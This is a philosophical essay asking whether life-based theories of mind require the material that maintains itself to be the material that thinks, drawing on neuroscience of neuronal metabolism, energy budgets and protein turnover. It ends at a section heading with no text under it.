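# Must the Material That Maintains Itself Be the Material That Thinks?

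## What life-based theories require and what “the same substrate” can mean

A life-based theory of mind holds that consciousness or cognition requires life, metabolism or self-production. The idea that life links the physical and the mental is old. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith finds versions of it in Aristotle, Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, and he gives two reasons why later philosophers lost interest. Biologists came to explain the activities of living things one by one, without a grand theory of life, and artificial intelligence research made it seem possible for a lifeless machine to have a mind. Godfrey-Smith thinks some of what followed was a mistake, and others agree.

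In animals, the cells that carry out mental processing also maintain themselves. Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a neuron passes signals to other neurons while also keeping itself intact and renewing the conditions of its own existence. No known animal thinks with one set of parts and lives with another, so theorists who say that minds need life have rarely had to say whether the living and the thinking must happen in the same material. But engineers could separate them, for example by building a robot that rebuilds its own body but thinks with a chip made elsewhere. Whether a life-based theory rules out a mind in such a robot depends on what the theory requires, and “the same substrate” can mean at least four different things.

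### Mind, material and computation

Consciousness here means experience. Seth follows Thomas Nagel in saying that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. It probably feels like something to be a bat and like nothing to be a stone. Cognition covers activities such as perceiving, remembering, learning and deciding. Even within one person, some cognition can occur without consciousness. Godfrey-Smith cites work on human vision in which one brain pathway handles object recognition and gives rise to visual experience, while another guides the reaching hand without any such experience. A theory can therefore hold that consciousness requires life but cognition does not, or the reverse.

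The substrate of a process is the physical material and parts in which it takes place. A physical process realizes a mental state if it makes it true that a system is in that state. When someone is thirsty, for example, some activity in the body realizes the thirst. Realizing something differs from simulating it. In Seth's example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather, because rain consists partly of water and the computer contains only a description of rain. With arithmetic the difference disappears, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them.

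Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. The computation in question is usually the kind Alan Turing described in 1936, in which a machine applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. Any hardware that can follow the rules can run the same computation. If this view is correct, upkeep matters to consciousness only because a machine that falls apart stops computing.

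The failure of computational functionalism would not by itself show that life matters. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines. They observe that someone can reject computational functionalism and still accept that a digital machine could be conscious if its hardware has some further architectural feature. That feature need not have anything to do with being alive, so a life-based theorist needs a positive reason for picking out living material.

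### Metabolism and self-production

Metabolism is the chemical activity by which a living thing takes in matter and energy and uses them to build, repair and run itself. People also use the word more loosely, in ways that would make the question about substrates trivial. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998; shorter version 1999) separated three senses of the word. She was concerned with life rather than mind, and wanted to know whether creatures that exist only inside a computer could count as alive.

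In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it needs energy to exist and to go on existing. Every running processor meets this condition, and so do software creatures. The botanist Tom Ray, for example, wrote self-copying programs that competed for computer memory in a virtual world called Tierra, and they would vanish if the computer lost power.

A stronger sense of metabolism adds that each individual has, or collects for itself, a finite packet of energy to use for its activities. The individual dies if its energy runs out and it cannot get more. Boden's example is Elmer and Elsie, a pair of robots that Grey Walter built around the middle of the twentieth century. They moved around on battery power and stopped periodically to recharge. By this standard they metabolized, but Walter had supplied their bodies, and they used none of the energy they collected to maintain those bodies.

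In the strongest sense of metabolism, which Boden identifies as the biologist's, an organism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to act. It has to synthesize new molecules that become part of it. Because everything physical tends towards disorder, it must keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. In practice, it also stores surplus energy, converts it into a chemical form such as ATP that its various processes can use, and gets rid of waste. Software creatures do not metabolize in this sense, and neither did any robot that Boden knew of. She does not insist on carbon, although she thinks it may turn out to be the only element that forms a wide enough range of stable and complex molecules.

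The question of whether the parts that think belong to the material a system maintains arises only for this strongest sense of metabolism, in which the system builds and maintains its own body. If metabolism meant only dependence on energy, the thinking parts of any working computer would already metabolize, and the question would be settled. If it meant budgeting, there would be no maintained material to ask about, because a budget for behaviour presupposes a body and doesn't maintain one.

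Many life-based theorists prefer to speak of self-production. Maturana and Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" for this in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, meaning an organization in which a network of processes regenerates the components that carry out those processes and maintains the boundary around them. The standard example is a living cell. A car factory is a standard contrast because it produces cars but not itself.

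Boden describes a 1977 computer model by Milan Zeleny that makes the steps easy to follow. A catalyst sits among simple units of raw material and joins pairs of them into links. At some distance from the catalyst, links bond into chains, and a chain that closes on itself becomes a membrane around the catalyst. Raw material can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and loose links cannot get out. When a link in the membrane occasionally decays, the broken ends can bond again and close the gap. The catalyst therefore produces the material for the membrane, and the membrane keeps the catalyst where it can continue to do so. Zeleny, Maturana and Varela did not consider the program alive, because its membrane enclosed no physical space and they count only physical self-production as life.

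Self-production and metabolism in Boden's strongest sense apply to much the same things, but Boden disagrees with Maturana and Varela about interruptions. Boden allows that a frozen spore is still alive if it could metabolize again in suitable conditions. For Maturana and Varela, a living system that loses its self-production has disintegrated, so self-production cannot pause. This affects what “maintained” should mean below. On Boden's view, a thinking part might count as maintained because its body can renew it, whereas on the stricter view the body would have to renew it continuously.

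### Claims about cognition and claims about consciousness

Maturana and Varela's claim about the mind concerns cognition, and it is very broad. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) held that “living as a process is a process of cognition”, even in organisms without a nervous system. On this view, oak trees and amoebae have knowledge, although the self-reflexive kind belongs to humans. Boden accepts much of what they say about life but rejects this claim. She thinks a biologist can describe how closely organisms have evolved to fit their surroundings without crediting all of them with knowledge, and that using the word so broadly only confuses people.

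The claim that every living thing is cognitive does not imply that every cognitive thing is alive, and only the second claim would rule out a lifeless thinker. Maturana's wording suggests that living and cognition are the same process, in which case both claims hold. If he meant only that life always brings some cognition, his view is not yet a life-based theory.

Evan Thompson, a philosopher who builds on Varela's work, defends what he and others call the enactive view. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) describes this as the claim that living beings are sense-making beings, which bring forth significance in their dealings with their environments. For example, a trace of sugar in the water is good only for something that has to feed. This view raises the question of whether every organism feels, a position Ernst Haeckel named “biopsychism”. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*,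 Thompson (2022) finds the case for biopsychism plausible but incomplete, because an organism can respond differently to what is good and bad for it without feeling good or bad. He considers the question unsettled between biopsychism and the rival position that only animals feel.

An earlier conference paper, *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience* (Thompson, 2018), defines biopsychism as the thesis that all and only living systems are sentient, which makes life both sufficient and necessary for sentience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth keeps only the necessity claim. He currently uses “biological naturalism” for the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. (John Searle, who introduced the term, used it for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's lower-level biology.) Seth's case for this claim about consciousness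 rests largely on the difficulty of separating what a brain does from the living material that does it. He treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and he accepts that a computer can have at least some forms of it.

Godfrey-Smith draws a similar line but says more about both sides of it. He reports that every metabolizing thing studied so far does something at least proto-cognitive, meaning that it senses events and responds in ways that help keep it alive. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the level of useful or harmful chemicals around it with the level a few seconds earlier. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving, and tumbles at random before setting off again if they are getting worse. This gives the bacterium something like a point of view and makes it a subject in a minimal sense, though Godfrey-Smith stops short of saying that it experiences anything.

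Godfrey-Smith accepts that a system with no metabolism can genuinely perceive, learn and remember, in a coarse-grained sense of those words, and he declines to say that it would only be faking. But he sees no reason to expect such a system to have experience much like ours. So Godfrey-Smith and Seth might count a lifeless robot that finds its way round a building as a thinker, though neither would take its success as a sign of feeling. On the enactive view, it is doubtful whether the robot thinks at all.

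None of these statements settles which parts of a thinking system have to be alive. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong “Substrate” for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) complains more generally that biological naturalists often leave it unclear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. He sorts them into two groups. Some think that without the right biology a machine could never achieve the broad range of abilities that consciousness requires. They must show both that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that computers cannot have it. Others think that a machine could match a frog or a human in every such ability and still feel nothing because it lacks certain low-level processes. They must explain why consciousness should make so little psychological difference.

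Godfrey-Smith seems to be at least halfway into the latter group, though Schwitzgebel tentatively places him in the former. He allows that a robot may really perceive and learn, but he emphasizes fine-grained activity inside living cells. Schwitzgebel rightly complains of unclarity, and much of it comes from the word “substrate”.

### Four requirements

“The same substrate” cannot mean the same atoms. Metabolism replaces the matter of a cell while the cell persists, so self-maintaining material is precisely the material that does not keep its atoms. Nor does it usefully mean the same kind of stuff. Imagine a body of carbon compounds with a processor inside it that a factory has made from similar carbon compounds. The two match chemically, and yet the processor plays no part in the body's rebuilding of itself. Godfrey-Smith and Seth both say that carbon as such is not their concern. What a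 life-based theorist may care about is how the parts that think stand to the activity that maintains things, and there are four conditions to tell apart:

- Same-system requirement: The system that thinks must, as a whole, maintain itself; the parts that do the thinking may be fixed.
- Maintained-parts requirement: The parts that do the thinking must be among those the system itself produces or renews.
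- Living-parts requirement: Each part that does the thinking must itself be self-producing, as a neuron is.
- Shared-process requirement: The activity that realizes cognition must directly affect, and be affected by, the activity that maintains the material.

In all of them, “thinking” is shorthand for whatever the theory ties to life, which is consciousness for Seth and cognition for Maturana. In the shared-process requirement, “the material” means the material of the thinking parts. A processor that steers its body towards food affects the body's upkeep, but it meets this requirement only if something is also maintaining the processor and the processing affects that maintenance.

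A system can meet the same-system requirement and fail the maintained-parts requirement. Boden discusses people with pacemakers, cochlear implants and artificial limbs. The person is alive and the implant is not, because the person's metabolism neither made it nor maintains it, however much it may come to feel like part of the body. Now suppose that the implants went further than the ear, until a manufactured device did all of someone's thinking while the rest of the body went on healing and feeding itself as before. The whole would still maintain itself, and the parts that think would be among the few things it did not maintain. (The words “produces or renews” in the maintained-parts requirement matter here. A device that the body had once grown for itself, as it grows the enamel of a tooth, would pass even if the body never touched it again.)

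*E. coli* meets the maintained-parts requirement but fails the living-parts requirement, at least if the parts that do its sensing and remembering are molecules. The cell builds those molecules from its own genes, and none of them produces itself. So if bacteria are cognitive, as Maturana holds, then cognition does not require living parts, unless the whole bacterium counts as its only thinking part.

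We have to invent a case that meets the living-parts requirement but fails the shared-process requirement. One would be an animal whose neurons feed and rebuild themselves in the ordinary way but signal using outside power, such as light. Its signals would neither use up nor trigger anything in the chemistry of repair, and repair would not alter the signals, so the same cells would carry out thinking and upkeep as separate processes. Real neurons may well be unable to work like this, but the case is coherent, which is enough to show that the living-parts requirement does not contain the shared-process requirement. The word "directly" matters here because even in this animal, a neuron that stopped repairing itself would eventually stop signalling. If so remote a dependence counted, every thinker with living parts would automatically meet the shared-process requirement.

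The shared-process requirement does not imply any of the others either. For example, a circuit could have an automatic repair rig next to it, with the circuit's activity setting how hard the rig works and each repair changing the circuit's activity. Thinking and upkeep would then affect each other directly, but the circuit would not be alive and would not renew anything by itself.

| Case | Same-system | Maintained-parts | Living-parts | Shared-process |
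|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living body with a manufactured device that does its thinking | yes | no | no | no |
| *E. coli*, with molecules as the thinking parts | yes | yes | no | possibly |
| Animal whose neurons signal on outside power | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Circuit coupled to an outside repair rig | no | no | no | yes |

The “possibly” reflects a remark of Seth's that the movement of bacteria towards or away from chemicals may be inseparable from their metabolism.

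There are fewer entailments among the four requirements than there seem to be. The maintained-parts requirement entails the same-system requirement if "the system itself" means a system that maintains itself as a whole, which is how life-based theorists normally think of an organism. Otherwise it does not, since a machine that reprinted its own processor while the rest of it rusted away would have maintained thinking parts but would not be a self-maintaining whole. The living-parts requirement does not entail the same-system requirement, since living cells can make up a whole that cannot maintain itself. But if the whole does maintain itself and its thinking parts are all self-producing, the maintained-parts requirement is met, because what a part does to renew itself is done within the system and by it. So for wholes that maintain themselves, the same-system, maintained-parts and living-parts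 requirements are successively stronger, and the shared-process requirement falls outside this series.

### The whole and its parts

The most important mistake to avoid is inferring that the thinking parts must be alive because the whole must be. A living person can have a wooden leg, so a living whole can have parts that aren't alive. Seth concludes that conscious AI would have to be living AI, which could mean either that the machine as a whole must be alive or that the hardware realizing its experience must be. His emphasis on what goes on inside single neurons suggests that he would require more than a living whole, but that further requirement needs its own argument.

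Campero and colleagues notice the same ambiguity in objections called enactivism. One version says that the system implementing the mind must have a certain biological complexity. Another says that a conscious thing must be part of a living system, which leaves open how that thing must itself be organized. A manufactured device inside a living body could meet the second requirement but not the first.

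Having living parts does not make a whole alive, either. Boden observes that a business or a whole society has living components but is not itself a living organism. Human bodies are alive at both levels. Maturana and Varela describe a body as a self-producing system made up of smaller self-producing systems, its cells. An ordinary animal's body maintains itself and produces neurons, which also maintain themselves. If life matters to the animal's mind, any of these three facts might be what matters, or some interaction between them. Studying healthy animals does not settle which, because all three facts are true of them.

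Some theorists may reject the division into parts. Maturana denied that the neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system and gave that role to conduct, the behaviour of the animal as a whole. If nothing smaller than the organism thinks, there are no "thinking parts" for the maintained-parts or living-parts requirement to apply to, and only a requirement on the whole organism remains. This reading fits the rest of what Maturana and Varela say, but it makes it hard to explain why the device in the invented patient above would be an obstacle, since the patient as a whole behaves and lives much as before.

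### Who does the maintaining

Which material a system maintains and what does the maintaining can vary independently. For example, a set of chemicals in a flask can keep itself going if each chemical helps to produce others in the set. Boden reports that Maturana and Varela don't call this self-production, because the wall of the flask sets the network's boundary and the network did not make the flask. The same reactions would count as self-production inside a membrane they had made themselves. The chemicals undergo the same renewal in both cases, but the cases differ in what provides the conditions for it.

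Some living things are borderline cases. *Carsonella*, a bacterium that Godfrey-Smith mentions, lives inside specialized cells of sap-sucking insects and has only 182 genes. It lacks genes for making membranes and for controlling its own division, and he thinks it might be better to regard it as a part of the insect's cell than as an organism. Its material is living material by any chemical standard, but it has lost much of its ability to produce itself. Every organism takes in food from outside, so the test is whether a system builds itself from its supplies, not whether it needs them. A system can pass this test partly.

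The same-system and maintained-parts requirements each specify what must be maintained and that the system itself must maintain it. Under the living-parts requirement, each thinking part must maintain itself. The shared-process requirement doesn't specify what does the maintaining, so the circuit with its repair rig could meet it. Theorists who stress precariousness, meaning that a system would cease to exist if its own activity stopped, care most about what does the maintaining. Others care mainly about what the material is like, so they might accept maintenance by something outside the system.

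Two test cases separate these questions. In one, a fixed processor controls a body that repairs and rebuilds itself. A fixed processor is computing hardware that carries out the cognition but neither rebuilds itself nor is rebuilt by the system it controls. The simplest example is the robot with a bought-in chip, in which the material that maintains itself is different from the material that thinks.

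In the other, a mind depends on hardware or tissue that others maintain, such as a program on servers whose failed parts technicians replace, or a culture of neurons that laboratory staff feed. Here the thinking material itself is maintained, but some or all of the work comes from outside the system that thinks.

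## How metabolism and signalling are connected in neurons

A neuron both sends signals and keeps itself alive, and these two test cases separate those activities. Physiologists know a good deal about how the two are connected in real neurons. Some connections are close and others are surprisingly loose, and the evidence ranges from direct measurement to pure modelling.

### From glucose to a spike

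A neuron runs mainly on glucose and oxygen, which it gets from the blood. In glycolysis, the first stage of breaking down glucose, enzymes split each glucose molecule into two pyruvate molecules. This yields a little ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. ATP releases energy when it loses a phosphate group and becomes ADP, which the cell then has to turn back into ATP.

Most of this recharging happens in the mitochondria, small compartments inside the cell. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, describe the steps. A cycle of reactions breaks down the pyruvate, and electrons from it pass along a chain of proteins in the mitochondrion's inner membrane. The chain uses their energy to push protons across the membrane, and oxygen takes up the electrons at the end. The protons flow back through the enzyme ATP synthase,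 driving it to make ATP from ADP. When a neuron uses little ATP, little ADP forms, so ATP synthase soon has little to convert and ATP production falls.

Most of the ATP that neurons use for signalling goes to pumps in their outer membrane. For each ATP it uses, a pump moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in, so sodium becomes scarce inside the cell and potassium becomes plentiful. Some potassium leaks back out through open channels and carries positive charge with it. This leaves the inside of the cell roughly 70 millivolts more negative than the outside, a voltage called the resting potential.

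A signal from another neuron usually arrives as a chemical transmitter, most often glutamate, which opens receptors in the receiving neuron's membrane. Sodium flows in and makes the inside of the cell less negative. If the voltage reaches a threshold, other sodium channels open, the sodium they admit opens more of them, and the voltage rises sharply. Then the channels close, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops. This event, called an action potential or spike, takes a few milliseconds at most. It travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of transmitter at the far end.

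During a spike, ions flow down gradients that the pumps have already built. This flow uses no ATP, but the pumps use ATP afterwards to put the sodium back. A neuron whose pumps stopped could keep firing until the gradients ran down. Signalling also affects metabolism, because each spike gives the pumps more sodium to remove, and the ADP they produce lets the mitochondria make more ATP. Whether this link is "direct" enough for the shared-process requirement is partly a matter of judgement, but it is certainly much more direct than the link in the invented animal whose neurons signal with light.

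### What the energy pays for

The usual method for estimating how much energy each of these steps uses goes back to Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They used anatomical and electrical data from rodents to estimate how many ions enter a neuron during each process, then converted those counts into ATP use. They estimated that spikes use the most, at 47% of the energy for signalling.

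That figure was too high because it relied on the giant axon of the squid. There, the inward flow of sodium overlaps with the outward flow of potassium and they partly cancel, so the axon takes in about four times the minimum sodium needed for a spike. Recordings from neurons in the mammalian cortex later showed only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) used the new value in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, which reduced the estimated energy use of a spike by about two thirds. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives the resulting figure as about 119 million ATP molecules per spike. The largest share of energy in the revised estimate goes to the receiving side of the synapse, where the cell has to pump out the sodium that glutamate let in.

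| Process | Cerebral cortex, 2001 | Cerebral cortex, 2012 | Cerebellar cortex, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors on the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Transmitter release | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Transmitter recycling | 3% | 4% | 3% |

All these shares come from models that combine measured ion flows with synapse counts and an average firing rate, which for the cerebral cortex is four spikes a second. Howarth and colleagues could check only the total. Their model of the cortex uses 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, including an allowance for upkeep, while measurements in rats give 33 to 50. They think the gap most likely comes from uncertainty about upkeep. The shares may still change. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a later review, agrees that the first budget overestimated the energy used by spikes,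 but suggests that it underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, the small packets that hold transmitter. When experimenters block ATP production, nerve endings quickly become much worse at retrieving vesicles.

The table leaves out what Howarth and colleagues call housekeeping, which includes replacing large molecules, transporting material along the axon and making up for protons that leak back into the mitochondria. Estimates of its share of total energy use range from 25% for rodent grey matter to 50% for the whole brain. If housekeeping uses 25%, spikes use 16% of the total and synapses 44%.

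Housekeeping is the part of the brain's energy use closest to self-production. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. These often-cited figures don't show how deeply thought depends on life, because at least half of that energy probably goes on signalling, and a busy data centre also uses a great deal of energy on signals. High consumption is metabolism only in the weakest of Boden's senses, that of needing energy to keep going.

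The energy that maintains the resting potential is harder to classify. Howarth and colleagues count it as signalling because a neuron without a resting potential could not fire. But the ion pumping that maintains the potential is also upkeep, because a neuron whose ion gradients collapsed would die. In the cerebellum, more than half of the "signalling" energy goes to maintaining resting potentials, mainly because the many granule cells each have a very long axon to maintain and fire rather little. There may be no fact about which of the two purposes this energy serves.

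### Firing less, or less precisely, when energy is short

Metabolism changes how a neuron signals even while the neuron still has fuel. It therefore does more than a radio's battery, which silences the radio when it goes flat but takes no part in the broadcast.

The simplest mechanism is the ATP-sensitive potassium channel. ATP inside the cell keeps this channel closed. When ATP runs low, more of the channels open, potassium leaves, and the inside of the neuron becomes more negative. Inputs that would have triggered a spike now fall short of the threshold, and the neuron saves the ATP it would have used to pump ions back afterwards. Chintaluri and Vogels class these channels among the "ATP savers", and they point out that closing them can have the opposite effect and make a neuron fire. The channel's response to ATP is well established, especially in the pancreas, where it controls insulin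 release. Its effect on firing in a healthy, well-fed brain is less certain. Still, the link is direct, because the molecule that powers the pumps also helps set how easily the cell fires.

The second mechanism involves the whole body. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 85% of normal. Control mice ate freely. All the mice could eat their fill shortly before the recordings, so that the results would reflect long-term restriction and not momentary hunger. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice, awake but with their heads held still, watched a film of natural scenes.

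The excitatory currents flowing into the neurons were 29% smaller in the food-restricted mice, yet the neurons fired as often as those of the controls. In slices of brain tissue, individual AMPA receptors, the glutamate receptors that carry these currents, conducted 37% less. Two changes made up for the weaker input. The neurons' electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting potential was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike.

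This energy saving made the neurons less precise. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to stripes or edges at one particular angle. In the food-restricted mice this preference was 32% broader, apparently because random fluctuations in voltage pushed the neurons over the threshold more often. A computer program could still determine from the recorded activity whether a mouse was looking at an outdoor scene or its home cage, but it was worse at distinguishing similar scenes from the same place. The mice also had trouble distinguishing similar patterns in a water maze, where they had to swim towards one striped pattern and away from another to find a hidden platform. They did as well as the controls when the angles of the patterns differed by 10 degrees and clearly worse at 7.5. At 5 degrees the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

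Padamsey and colleagues measured the currents, the firing, the broader tuning and the behaviour, but they calculated the 29% saving in ATP from the currents, using the rule of one ATP for every three sodium ions. They checked the direction of the effect separately, in mice with a fluorescent sensor for ATP in their neurons. After the researchers blocked the production of ATP, the sensor's signal faded more slowly in the food-restricted mice, so their neurons were using less. The explanation of why precision fell relies partly on simulated neurons.

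The most informative result concerns leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. Leptin was low in the food-restricted mice even after a meal, and ten days of added leptin returned both the tuning of their neurons and the decoding of similar scenes to normal. The neurons' precision therefore depended on this hormone, acting on the cortex directly or through other brain areas, rather than simply on whether they had enough ATP. A phone that dims its screen when its battery gauge reads low works in a similar way, which suggests that this kind of link does not need living material. The effect may not hold for all mice. The group's follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, notes that the original animals were male and that little was known about whether female brains adapt in the same way.

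### Spikes as a form of upkeep

The third mechanism would link signalling and upkeep most closely, but it has the least evidence. Neurons often fire without any input, in sleeping animals and even in a dish, even though spikes use energy. Chintaluri and Vogels propose that some of these spikes protect the cell.

Electrons that escape from the chain of proteins in the mitochondria form reactive oxygen species, which are useful as signals in small amounts and toxic in large ones. Electrons escape when demand for ATP is high, because more of them are moving along the chain. They can also escape when demand is very low, because ADP is then scarce, ATP synthase stalls, protons build up behind the membrane, and electrons held up on the chain leak away. Production of these species is therefore lowest somewhere in between. If a neuron with very low demand for ATP fired a spike, its pumps would use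 some ATP, which would supply ADP and get the chain moving again.

To fire at the right times, a neuron would need some way of telling the two dangers apart. The level of reactive oxygen species isn't enough, because it rises in both. Chintaluri and Vogels therefore give their model neuron a signal

M = R × (A − A₀)

where R is the level of reactive oxygen species, A is the amount of ATP, and A₀ is the amount at which R would be lowest. M is large and positive when the cell has unused ATP, and negative when it has run low. Above an upper threshold, the model neuron fires without input. Below a lower one, it does not fire even when its inputs would normally make it. If each spike is expensive, occasional single spikes are enough to restore the balance, and if spikes are cheap it takes a burst. Different costs therefore produce different firing patterns, and many of them look like patterns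 that experimenters have recorded.

All of this is modelling. Researchers have seen reactive oxygen species rise at low demand in other types of cell, but Chintaluri and Vogels say that nobody has observed this in neurons. They also assume, but have not shown, that ATP synthase is the step that limits ATP production in neurons. They make predictions that experiments could disprove, and they list more than fifteen pathways by which a cell's metabolic state might act on its ion channels.

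If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, a protective spike would help maintain the neuron using the same kind of event that neurons use to signal. The spike might still contribute nothing to thought and just be noise that the rest of the brain has to tolerate. They think it may do more, and they support this with a simulated network in which such spikes help sustain activity, but a simulation can't show that real brains use them.

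### How long the molecules last

Even a neuron that never fires has to break down worn-out proteins and build new ones. Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018), in *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, measured how quickly this happens. They fed mice a diet containing a heavy form of the amino acid lysine for 5, 14 or 21 days, then measured how much of it had ended up in each protein in the brain. Animals reuse lysine from old proteins, so a new protein can contain old lysine. The researchers estimated that only about half of the lysine in new brain proteins comes straight from food, and corrected for the rest with a mathematical model that they checked in several independent ways.

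They obtained lifetimes for about 3,500 proteins, using "lifetime" to mean half-life, the time the cell takes to replace half of a protein's molecules. In the cortex, most half-lives fell between 3 and 13 days. The glutamate receptors that carry fast signals, including those that weakened in Padamsey's mice, had half-lives of about 9 to 10 days.

If a receptor protein has a half-life of 9 days, half of the original molecules remain after 9 days, a quarter after 18 days, and 1/1024 (about 0.1%) after 90 days, which is ten half-lives. A mouse may still remember something it learned three months ago, although hardly any of the receptor molecules its synapses contained then are left. The calculation assumes that a molecule's chance of breaking down does not change with its age, which Fornasiero and colleagues found to be true of most proteins.

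Another type of glutamate receptor, mGluR2, has a longer half-life of about 21 days, so about 5% of its molecules would remain after 90 days. Some brain proteins have half-lives of several hundred days. With a half-life of 300 days, 81% of the original molecules would remain after 90 days and nearly a fifth after two years, which is most of a mouse's life. The longer-lived proteins include the histones that package DNA, parts of the pores in the nucleus, and components of myelin, the insulation that other cells wrap around axons. The protein filaments that stiffen axons also last unusually long, as do parts of ATP synthase, which makes the ATP that powers the replacement of other proteins. Because mature neurons do not divide, they keep most of their DNA for life, apart from repairs.

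Human neurons seem to follow a similar pattern. *Multi-modal proteomic characterization of lysosomal function and proteostasis in progranulin-deficient neurons* reports a median protein half-life of about 4 days in neurons grown from human stem cells, but many histones, nuclear-pore proteins and proteins of the inner mitochondrial membrane have half-lives of more than 20 days. Half-lives in living brains are probably longer, because Fornasiero and colleagues found that proteins turn over much faster in a dish than in an animal.

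Real neurons might fail the maintained-parts requirement if it demanded constant renewal, because some of their proteins are long-lived. They meet the requirement because the cell made those proteins. Regular replacement is therefore unnecessary, and a theorist who stresses the constant flow of matter through living things has to explain why the long-lived parts of a neuron are exempt.

Replacing proteins can also be part of cognition. According to *Local and global influences on protein turnover in neurons and glia*, learning and forming memories require the brain to make new proteins and break down old ones. When cultured neurons strengthen or weaken their synapses, they make more of some proteins and less of others. The machinery that maintains a neuron therefore also changes how it will respond in future, and the neuron's activity helps determine which proteins that machinery makes. This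 is stronger evidence for the shared-process requirement than the amount of energy neurons use. But these changes happen over hours and days, so they don't show whether a thought that lasts half a second depends on protein synthesis at all.

### Fuel from astrocytes, blood and other organs

Neurons build their own proteins and run their own pumps, but they are self-producing only within a body that keeps them supplied. Chintaluri and Vogels note that healthy mature neurons have no known long-term energy reserves. Neurons rely on the heart and lungs for oxygen and on the gut and liver for glucose. During starvation they can also burn ketone bodies, which the liver makes from fat. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, people lose consciousness about 15 seconds after the heart stops, and neurons in the cortex and elsewhere begin to die within four to seven minutes.

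A neuron's closest suppliers are the astrocytes, star-shaped cells that lie between neurons and blood vessels. They clear up used glutamate and store a little glucose as glycogen. Researchers have disagreed about how much astrocytes also feed active neurons since the 1990s, when Luc Pellerin and Pierre Magistretti proposed the astrocyte-neuron lactate shuttle. In this hypothesis, glutamate from an active synapse prompts nearby astrocytes to take up glucose and break it down into lactate. The astrocytes export the lactate, and the neurons convert it into pyruvate and burn it in their mitochondria.

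Some experiments fit the shuttle well. *The Crosstalk Between Brain Energy Metabolism and Neuropathic Pain*, a review that favours it, describes tests in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Depriving the tissue of glucose halved transmission between neurons. Supplying glucose to the astrocytes alone restored it, as did supplying lactate, but the glucose didn't help if the experimenters blocked lactate transport. These results show that neurons can use lactate from astrocytes as fuel when glucose is scarce, but not that they normally do.

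Most of the evidence against the shuttle comes from neurons with glucose available. Díaz-García, Mongeon and colleagues (2017), in *Neuronal stimulation triggers neuronal glycolysis and not lactate uptake*, found that neurons break down more glucose themselves when stimulated. *Neurons require glucose uptake and glycolysis in vivo* (2023) describes mice whose hippocampal neurons lacked either their main glucose transporter or an enzyme for glycolysis. These mice developed learning and memory problems as they aged, which suggests that lactate from astrocytes could not fully make up for the loss. Too much glycolysis can also harm neurons. In *Weak neuronal glycolysis sustains cognition and organismal fitness*, mice whose neurons were engineered to break down glucose at a high rate developed abnormal mitochondria and declined cognitively.

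Two research groups removed GLUT1, the main glucose transporter of astrocytes, and in both cases the mice's memory remained intact. The Transmitter's *Food for thought* reports that in Maite Solas's mice the astrocytes used less glucose than usual while the brain as a whole used more, which suggests that the neurons were taking up more glucose. But *Astrocytic GLUT1 deletion in adult mice enhances glucose metabolism* found that astrocytes without GLUT1 more than doubled their glucose consumption. Those astrocytes may well have still been exporting lactate, so the healthy memory of these mice isn't evidence against the lactate shuttle.

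The original proponents still defend the idea. Pellerin told The Transmitter that neurons also use glucose but prefer lactate when it is available. Magistretti, whose company is developing a drug to increase the supply of lactate, maintains that highly active neurons run mainly on it. Others suspect that lactate is more of a signal than a fuel in some conditions, or that neurons sometimes supply it to astrocytes. On the present evidence, active neurons use glucose of their own and can use lactate from astrocytes, and the mix probably varies with the brain region and the circumstances. All sides agree that neurons need fuel from outside, but they disagree about which cell breaks down the glucose first.

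A neuron still counts as self-producing because it builds itself from its supplies. But every neuron in a healthy brain depends on a supply, so a theorist can't exclude tissue kept alive by machines on that basis alone.

### From interaction to requirement

In the animals that physiologists study, the cells that signal also metabolize, and each activity affects the other. The influences range from ADP left over by the pumps to hormones released by body fat. Seth relies on such facts when he doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from its living material, but they don't show that the two are inseparable. Everyone who thinks also has a liver, which affects their thinking by controlling the supply of glucose, but few people would conclude that a mind must have a liver.

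To show that cognition requires the interaction between metabolism and signalling, an experimenter would need to remove it while keeping the neurons supplied and in good repair, then test whether the animal could still perceive, remember and decide. The experiments so far have only altered the interaction. Padamsey's mice saw less sharply when their leptin was low, but they could still see, learn the maze and find the platform. One would expect this if metabolism only adjusts how well the brain works to limit its energy use, but also if metabolism is part of thinking and the experiment changed it only a little.

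## The argument that brain function cannot be separated from living material

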